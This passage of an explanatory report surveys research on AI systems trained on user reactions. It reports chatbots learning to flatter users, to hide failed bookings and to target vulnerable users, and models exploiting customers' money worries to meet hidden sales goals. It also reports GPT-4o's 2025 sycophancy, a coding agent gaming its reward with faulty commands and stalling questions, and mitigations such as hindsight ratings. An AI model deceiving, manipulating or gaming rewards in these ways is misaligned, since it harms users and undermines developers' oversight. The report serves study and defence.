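Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original, because the test questions didn't contain the hints that set off the harmful behaviour. Reading real conversations would be a better check, but a developer who picked 100 at random would still have a 13% chance of missing the exploitable users entirely. Adding safety data to the training and filtering out harmful conversations only partly helped.

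The researchers argue in their post that the number of exploitable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if only a tiny fraction of its training text mentions the city, as long as that fraction contains enough text. If the same is true of exploitable users, a popular chatbot is at greater risk than a small one, because 2% of a million users is 20,000 people.

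### How realistic the simulated users were

One objection is that the chatbot's bad behaviour is unsurprising, because the researchers designed users who reward it. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the design are unrealistic, since booking tools don't always fail and people who try something harmful don't reliably come back happier. They say their aim was to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be. The targeting result also requires only a small minority of users to give exploitable feedback. Some real users probably do, because they like to hear that they are right, judge an answer before they know its consequences, or can't see what the chatbot has done.

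This reply works best for bookings, because no user can see the failed tool. The therapy result depends on more assumptions. Vulnerable people would have to reward harmful advice fairly consistently, be identifiable from their notes or messages, and leave enough feedback for the chatbot to learn the pattern. Simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in one of every eight conversations, whereas users of Meta's chatbot left a heart on about one message in a thousand. A company with enough traffic could make up the difference, but a smaller one might never collect enough reactions from vulnerable users.

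Williams and colleagues did not test real users, citing the cost and the ethical problems. They point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because a chatbot usually has no information about the evaluator but may have a lot about its user.

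Language models are also imperfect stand-ins for people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and the language models were less likely than people to accuse the service agent of doing something wrong. The agent succeeded in 64% of tasks with human customers and in up to 78% with simulated ones. GPT-5.1 also rated the quality of the conversations more favourably than people did. Real customers might therefore punish a false booking confirmation more severely than simulated ones, though only once they discovered it.

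Small changes to a simulation can also alter its results. In a test reported in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), telling simulated customers to use fewer polite phrases moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty category.

A system may also learn to exploit quirks of the language model that plays the user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent with a highly predictable simulated user, and the agent's reward rose while its real ability to do the task declined. Training with a more varied simulated user avoided the decline. Quirks are unlikely to explain everything that Williams and colleagues found, because flattery and hidden errors can please people too. The quirks may still have affected how quickly the behaviour appeared and how extreme it became.

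### Newer models and real audiences

Llama-3-8B was a small model in 2024 and is now old. Williams and colleagues also found a large increase in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, so a peculiarity of Llama is an unlikely explanation. But even the largest Gemma-2 model, with 27 billion parameters, is still small, and a more capable model might have firmer safety training or be better at finding weaknesses.

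In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, though it was often rare to begin with. With one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the one exception, Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

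El and Zou also showed some of the sales texts to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Training on a simulated audience had made the texts more persuasive to a real one. The model seems to have become more persuasive mainly by honest means, since the share of texts containing misleading claims rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

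A more recent experiment trained a chatbot on conversations with up to four replies, using DeepSeek 4.1 Flash to play a patient. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that the chatbot still learned to exploit the reward model that scored its replies, for example by asking several questions at once. This confirms that longer conversations don't prevent a system from gaming its reward. It isn't evidence of manipulation, though, because asking several questions at once is annoying but doesn't exploit a patient's weaknesses.

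Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the newest models without training them on feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, they gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and a hidden sales goal. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the goal, the assistant always recommended the refund. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

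Fourteen of the 15 models followed such goals, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. To check that the models were responding to the weakness itself, Jiang and colleagues compared each message with one in which the customer said the opposite, for example that money was no problem. When the goal was stated openly, the nine open-weight models (those that anyone can download) exploited customers who mentioned money problems 10.4 percentage points more often than those who said the opposite. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. But the models exploited customers who claimed some knowledge more often than those who admitted knowing little.

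The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the company's goal in no more than 2.1% of its replies. A capable model can largely resist an instruction to work against a customer. It might not resist training on thumbs-ups, though, because that training changes the model itself. The Llama chatbot, for example, had behaved well in almost all cases before its training began.

Researchers can also test how existing models manipulate real people, without training the models on those people's reactions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) ran such a test in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. Jiang and colleagues report that the study had 10,101 participants and found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. Counting manipulative replies in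 a simulation is therefore a poor way to estimate the harm to real users.

Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave advisers based on GPT-4o a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. If users can't tell that an adviser is working against them, their thumbs-up ratings will reward it.

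## What real users' reactions reward

Unlike simulated users, real users don't rate answers by rules that researchers have chosen. Companies have still trained products on real users' heart and thumb reactions and their keystrokes, and some have published the results. Other researchers have tested how flattering or affectionate chatbots affect their users.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta's users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so a system trained only on real hearts would almost never receive a reward. Han and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart, given the answer and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

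The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score also correlated closely (0.95) with the actual change in hearts.

It was less clear how useful hearts were as a signal. New users who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, but a share of hearts ten percentage points higher went with only 8% higher odds of staying. The link may exist simply because people who enjoy chatbots both give more hearts and keep coming back. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

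Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger chatbot. In all three, reward models that had learned from annotators scored helpfulness, which had a weight of 0.7, and safety, which had a weight of 0.3. The versions differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

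| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

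The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version with the highest weight on hearts. Han and colleagues found that the rewards for hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, so the drop doesn't mean that users dislike helpful answers. They attribute it to spreading limited training effort over one more goal. Helpfulness made up 70% of the total weight in the first version but 54% in the third. Unlike helpfulness, safety tended to conflict with hearts.

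The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart as they end a chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The chatbot also learned to ask about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the third version wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, and did so again after each new line of gibberish.

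The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Random assignment is good evidence that the training caused the extra hearts. But a user who answers an early goodbye with a heart may be no more satisfied than before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

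OpenAI combines several rewards in training, such as those for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs reward is added with a weight of 0.3, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, even though the main reward's scores haven't changed.

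OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, and the model had been trained to get good ones, so a good result was to be expected even if the advice had become worse. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings.

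By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when users' ratings look good. It started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned trials in which volunteers could comment on some new versions before release. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

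In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of. But Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons applies here too, because a system can also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people.

The incident shows that a model can please users in a trial and still be badly sycophantic. It's unclear how much the thumbs reward contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a test that removed only that reward.

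### Which Claude conversations get a thumbs-up

Researchers can also check which real conversations people rate highly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might leave users less in control of their own lives. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

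A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. They distinguish three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot may give the user false beliefs or strengthen them, for example by confirming that intelligence agencies are stalking them.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict.
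- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, for example by sending a love interest whatever the chatbot writes.

This is broader than manipulation. Someone who asks a chatbot to run their love life may get exactly what they asked for, and the potential exists even if the advice turns out well. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which is dangerous only if the doctor acts against the patient's interests.

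Claude models rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common kind of severe potential, appeared in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe.

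The thumbs data come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for each of the three kinds of harm. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened, the result depended on the kind. The share was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs, but still above average where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

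The contrast matters because people can only give a low rating for a harm they have noticed. A woman who asks for a message ending a relationship may give the polished draft a thumbs-up, send it, and regret it the next day. Some users in the study came back after sending such messages and said things like "it wasn't me". But if a user likes the draft and never returns, the thumbs-up is the only feedback, and a model trained on it will learn that the draft was a success.

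Asking for ratings later could therefore catch some bad advice about actions. It would catch far fewer false beliefs, because a man now convinced that his family is spying on him is grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. Most users who acted on such beliefs, for example by ending relationships, showed no regret in the conversation.

Part of the contrast follows from the method. Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret as one of the main signs that someone had acted against their values, and people who express regret are likely to leave poor ratings. The thumbs ratings also applied to whole conversations, so users may have liked the clear writing or the friendly tone rather than the loss of control. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

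A further test suggests that training doesn't have to pass on the bias in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and kept the answer scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers increases the reward model's influence on the result, but the share of disempowering answers changed little. Overall, the reward model neither rewarded nor discouraged disempowerment.

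In the sample of rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Flattering advice

The Claude ratings can't show whether flattery itself earned the thumbs-up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that, across their tests, 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. On average, the models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

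In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The endorsing chatbot sided with users about as often as leading commercial models did.

People who talked to the endorsing chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale (25%). They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by half a point (10%). Yet they rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

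Two other experiments, with 1,605 people, used invented conflicts and a single written reply. The effects were larger, with increases of 62% and 43% in how right people felt. Whether the reply's style was warm or neutral made no clear difference to their judgements. It also didn't matter whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI, although people trusted the supposed person more, so a label such as "written by AI" would probably not protect users from flattery. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one.

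Flattery may have a smaller effect than these figures suggest, because Cheng and colleagues compared it with disapproval. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people marking down a chatbot that criticised them. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some participants may have been justified in thinking they were right. Each person also had only one conversation, so the study doesn't show whether they would have tired of the flattery.

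### Liking an AI less but wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

The researchers changed how much the AI sought a relationship by adding a steering vector to its hidden states, as UPSHIFT does for personal preferences. Adding the full vector made the AI joke, express feelings, confide in people and claim experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the AI cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the AI.

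Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less every year and still crave them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. They found both about equally helpful throughout. A developer who compared the versions on the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking ones a month later.

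Measures of wanting developed differently. Over the month, sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew faster, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People who had used these versions were also 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future at the end of the study. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

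Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own ratings changed.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Didn't rise | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

The last group has the pattern that worries addiction researchers. Using a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one led to about one extra case for every 23 people. When people also talked about emotional topics rather than politics, there was one extra case for every 11.

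Almost a quarter of users showed this pattern, but they weren't necessarily addicted. A small drop in liking with a small rise in sadness was enough to count, and the pattern also occurred with the cold versions. Missing something can also be a sign that it was good for you. But when Kirk and colleagues looked for benefits, they found only a slight improvement in mood straight after conversations with the relationship-seeking versions. After four weeks, those versions had made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being.

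People liked the moderately relationship-seeking version best and became most attached to it, while the most intense version put some of them off. A developer who adjusted an AI to maximise ratings would therefore probably stop near the moderate setting, where attachment was also highest. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already slightly more than halfway from neutral to that setting.

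### What engagement rewards on social media

Social media companies have been training on reactions for much longer. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or spending at least two minutes on it. Critics blamed such rankings for spreading anger, but users might have chosen to follow angry people or enjoyed angry posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a study designed to separate these explanations.

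In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each. One set held the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the other held the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the posts in random order and said which emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see more like it.

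The posts the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), and the political ones showed more hostility towards the other side (by 0.24). After reading those political posts, people also felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The algorithm's picks left people feeling more of every emotion the researchers measured, including happiness and anger. The researchers had expected people to feel happier and less angry, since platforms want users to return.

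Yet users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform when their feed was ranked by the algorithm than when it showed the most recent posts. So the ranking increased use without giving people more of the political content they said they wanted, as one would expect if it learned mainly from the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

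Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the posts that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisan content and hostility, but it may also have reinforced people's existing views by showing more posts they agreed with, which is a risk of asking people what they want. Nobody used this timeline for long, so its long-term effects are unknown.

Predicting users' behaviour more accurately doesn't seem to bring a feed closer to their values. Stanford University (2026) describes a newer study of X's "For You" feed, in which the content moved further from users' stated values as the algorithm got better at predicting their behaviour. The study also found that people who call themselves Democrats get more posts designed to enrage them, although 404 Media (2026) reports that the exact reason is unclear. An algorithm that predicts replies more accurately will find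 more posts that people will answer, whether or not they are glad to have seen them.

### Code that programmers accept

Reactions are sometimes better guides. Cursor makes a code editor that suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains its model on whether programmers accept these suggestions. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Every one and a half to two hours, Cursor can release an updated version and collect reactions to it for the next round of training.

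In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance and -0.05 at a 20% chance. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

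The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer to read and reject. Rewarding only the number of accepted suggestions would not have trained the model to make fewer suggestions.

A programmer's reaction to a code suggestion is informative because they often know roughly what they were about to write and can compare the suggestion with it in seconds. They also have to deal with the consequences of a bad suggestion themselves, and flattery can't make the code work. A rejection is fairly clear evidence too, whereas the absence of a heart reaction means very little.

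Programmers can accept code and later have to delete it, so GitHub's *The road to better completions* also reports how much accepted code they keep. A newer model for GitHub's Copilot assistant raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted characters that users kept by 20%. The amount of code kept is closer to what programmers want, although buggy code can stay in a program for years.

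Even in programming, a system can learn to game its reward. Cursor has since used a similar method for Composer, an AI agent that makes larger changes to a program, and can release several improved versions a day. In live tests with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But during training, the agent also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing faulty commands to its software tools. It learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions too, because it couldn't lose points for a bad edit it hadn't made.

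### How strong the evidence is

There is strong evidence that people reward flattery, at least at first. Cheng and colleagues found this preference in three randomised experiments with analyses planned in advance, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of real Claude conversations fit the same pattern. It is less certain how long the preference lasts, because Kirk and colleagues' participants gradually lost much of their initial enthusiasm for an affectionate AI, though affection is related to flattery rather than identical to it.

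The evidence that training on real reactions makes chatbots more flattering is weaker, though still fairly convincing. Meta's test is the best evidence of cause and effect, because it changed the weight on hearts and compared the results on randomly assigned users. But the test showed increases in cheerfulness and farewells, and a chatbot can be cheerful without misleading anyone. GPT-4o did become sycophantic, but OpenAI had changed several things at once. Williams and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect of training on feedback, but their users were simulated. Because each study has a different weakness, they are less likely to all be wrong. The effect also has a simple explanation. If people rate flattering answers more highly and nothing else in the training counts against flattery, a system that learns from the ratings will tend to flatter.

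The claim that such systems lastingly change people's preferences is still mostly a prediction. Kirk and colleagues come closest to showing it. They found that a month with a relationship-seeking AI made people want more AI companionship. However, the researchers set the AI's behaviour themselves, so it hadn't learned from anyone's reactions to encourage attachment. They also measured the change at the end of the four weeks, which doesn't show how long it lasts. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation changed how people saw one conflict, and Milli and colleagues recorded people's feelings immediately after reading.

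A direct test would be to train a chatbot on the reactions of one group of users, give a second group a version without that training, and then, some months after both groups have stopped using it, ask them what they want from an AI. Meta carried out the first half of this experiment when it assigned users to its three versions, but Han and colleagues report only how many hearts those users left.

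## Ways to adapt without manipulating

Developers can reduce the risk of manipulation before anyone has measured it. They can change how a system learns what a user wants, when people judge its output, which outcomes earn reward, which parts of its behaviour adapt, and how much control users have over what it remembers. Legislators have also begun to ban some practices.

### Asking when unsure

An assistant that doesn't know what its user wants can ask. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system built on this idea at Meta. In the paper's example, Kate asks a robot for her favourite drink. The robot has no notes about her, so it asks what she likes, brings a Coke and stores the answer. The next day she says she is sleepy and asks for a drink. The robot brings another Coke, she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy,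 and it stores that too. Later she switches to coffee, and the robot updates its note when she complains about the tea.

PAHF keeps a separate set of short notes for each user. Before acting, it looks up the relevant notes and asks a question if the request is still ambiguous. When the user answers or complains, a language model checks whether the message contains a preference worth keeping ("thank you" doesn't) and, if so, condenses it into a note. If a similar note already exists, the model merges the two.

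The researchers tested PAHF with 40 simulated users of a household and office robot and 20 simulated online shoppers. The agent first learned from feedback, then handled new requests without feedback. The researchers then changed every user's preferences and repeated both stages. The table shows the percentage of new requests that each version handled correctly.

| Version | Robot, original preferences | Robot, changed preferences | Shop, original preferences | Shop, changed preferences |
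|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory and questions | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory and corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory, questions and corrections (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, but it also prevented many early mistakes. After the robot's users changed their preferences, the version that could only ask questions did worse than the one with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and stopped asking.

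A mathematical result explains why the two work well together. Suppose a user makes T requests and changes preferences K times, and a fraction γ (gamma) of the requests is ambiguous. The agent asks k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question divides the possibilities evenly among m answers. The expected number of mistakes then grows no faster than

K + γT/m^k.

With 1,000 requests, five changes of preference, a fifth of the requests ambiguous, and two questions with four possible answers each, the agent would make 5 + 200/16, or about 18, mistakes. An agent that never asked would keep making mistakes on a fixed share of the 200 ambiguous requests. The proof assumes that users answer accurately and correct the agent's mistakes. If a user politely drinks tea they didn't want, the agent keeps its outdated note of their preference.

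Asking can also shape the answer. The simulated users had scripted preferences that no question could change, so the experiment can't show how large this effect is. It may be considerable with real people. The students in the mug experiment valued the same mug very differently depending on the question, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often make up an opinion when someone asks for one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) also cites a 2008 article for the argument that actions create preferences as well as revealing them.

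If the robot asks Kate whether she wants Coke or Sprite, she may pick Coke without caring much. The robot then records Coke as her favourite, brings it every day, and may give her a habit she didn't have before. An open question, or one that allows "I don't mind", is less likely to do this. A developer could measure the effect by varying the wording at random and checking whether the notes about users differ. Some questions are better not asked at all. Asking the gambler who wants to quit "Would you like to see tonight's odds?" is a way of offering them.

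### Judging after the outcome is known

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. The claim could earn a good rating because the customer hadn't yet bought a television and discovered that the claim was false.

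Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and expose people to bad advice, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. A language model played the customer, talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy. The model judged which of two conversations was better only after the simulation revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course) and used them for training.

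This removes the reward for false hope because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Praising a television, for example, doesn't improve the simulated television's resolution. The simulation may contain factual errors, but the chatbot can't influence them by raising the customer's expectations.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on simulated hindsight. They scored each decision 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. If the product met it, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

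| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The benefit also carried over to other tasks, though sometimes only slightly. On a test of sycophancy, where a lower score is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 70.0%, and the model trained with hindsight scored 66.7%.

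Shopping suits this method unusually well because product features, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, can be checked against requirements that Liang, Hu and colleagues gave participants in advance. Whether a woman was right to leave her husband can't be checked against a table of features. The researchers accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

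The method also treats the person's preferences as fixed. It corrects false expectations about an outcome, but it doesn't help when the system has changed the standards the person uses to judge that outcome, as with Bob after his conversion. One partial solution is to record what a person wants before the conversation and use that as the standard afterwards. The gambler's stated aim was to bet less, so an assistant could ask him a month later whether he had done so, instead of whether he had enjoyed using the app. He would still need a way to change that aim.

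### Changing what earns reward

A recommender can earn clicks by two routes:

recommendation → click

recommendation → changed preferences → more clicks later

A system can earn reward by showing people something they already want or by changing what they want. A developer can penalize the system for changing what people want, or stop counting the reward it earns that way.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose to charge for it. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen, so that it could predict how users' preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody had released yet. They then compared the predicted preferences with changes they considered reasonably safe. Each item a user chooses receives three scores:

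total = value to the user now + value to the user at the start + value to the user after a random feed.

The random feed represents life without a recommender. In Bob's case, a conspiracy video scores 100 with the converted Bob but −100 with each of the other two versions, for a total of −100. If Bob hasn't changed, doing nothing scores 10 with each of the three, for a total of 30, so converting him is no longer the higher-scoring choice. But Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so the penalty would also discourage the recommender from getting her off the couch.

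The researchers tested the penalty on simulated users who became easier to please if their preferences moved in a certain direction. The table shows the recommendations' total value, measured by each standard.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers only the next step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
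| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty led users to value items they would have found worthless at the start. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30%, to below the short-sighted recommender's level. Few companies would voluntarily accept such a loss, although the simulation was designed to reward manipulation and the loss may be smaller elsewhere.

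Those figures come from training with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. When the researchers trained the penalised recommender on the neural network's predictions instead, it did almost as well, with a true combined score of 15.52 compared with 16.05. The predictions were much less accurate for the recommender without a penalty, which had an estimated score of 7.17 and a true score of 3.36. The network still ranked the two correctly, but it underestimated how much harm the worse one did. A company that approved any recommender with an estimated score above a fixed threshold might therefore approve a manipulative one.

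The method also requires a formula for how preferences lead to choices. With simulated users, the researchers could compare their estimates with the true preferences. With real users, they could check only whether the network predicted clicks, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that opposite preferences can predict the same clicks.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead stop counting the reward that arrives by the lower route. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are an example. Ordinary training rewards an action a according to

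reward(a, preferences after a),

while their method uses

reward(a, preferences after a default action).

One approach rewards the AI for giving people what they want, but has it score its actions as if they had no effect on what people want.

They illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, which is worth 10 points if it is clear. The long way round is worth 1. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot with the new objective calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. The robot responds to changes in the world without having a reason to cause them. (It also has no reason to pull anyone out of the river, so a real robot would need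 other rules too.)

In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues used the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' experiment, whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The new objective added less than 15% to the training time and caused no meaningful loss of accuracy. It slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that picked topics at random changed its users a little, and an accurate one changes them more because it keeps showing them the same topics.

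Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if accidental influence is fairly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the articles a person finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still pick those articles. The researchers also deliberately let the system earn reward by making users more loyal, which they regard as a fair result of good service. A developer worried about compulsive use would have to treat loyalty as delicate too.

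### Choosing what counts as no influence

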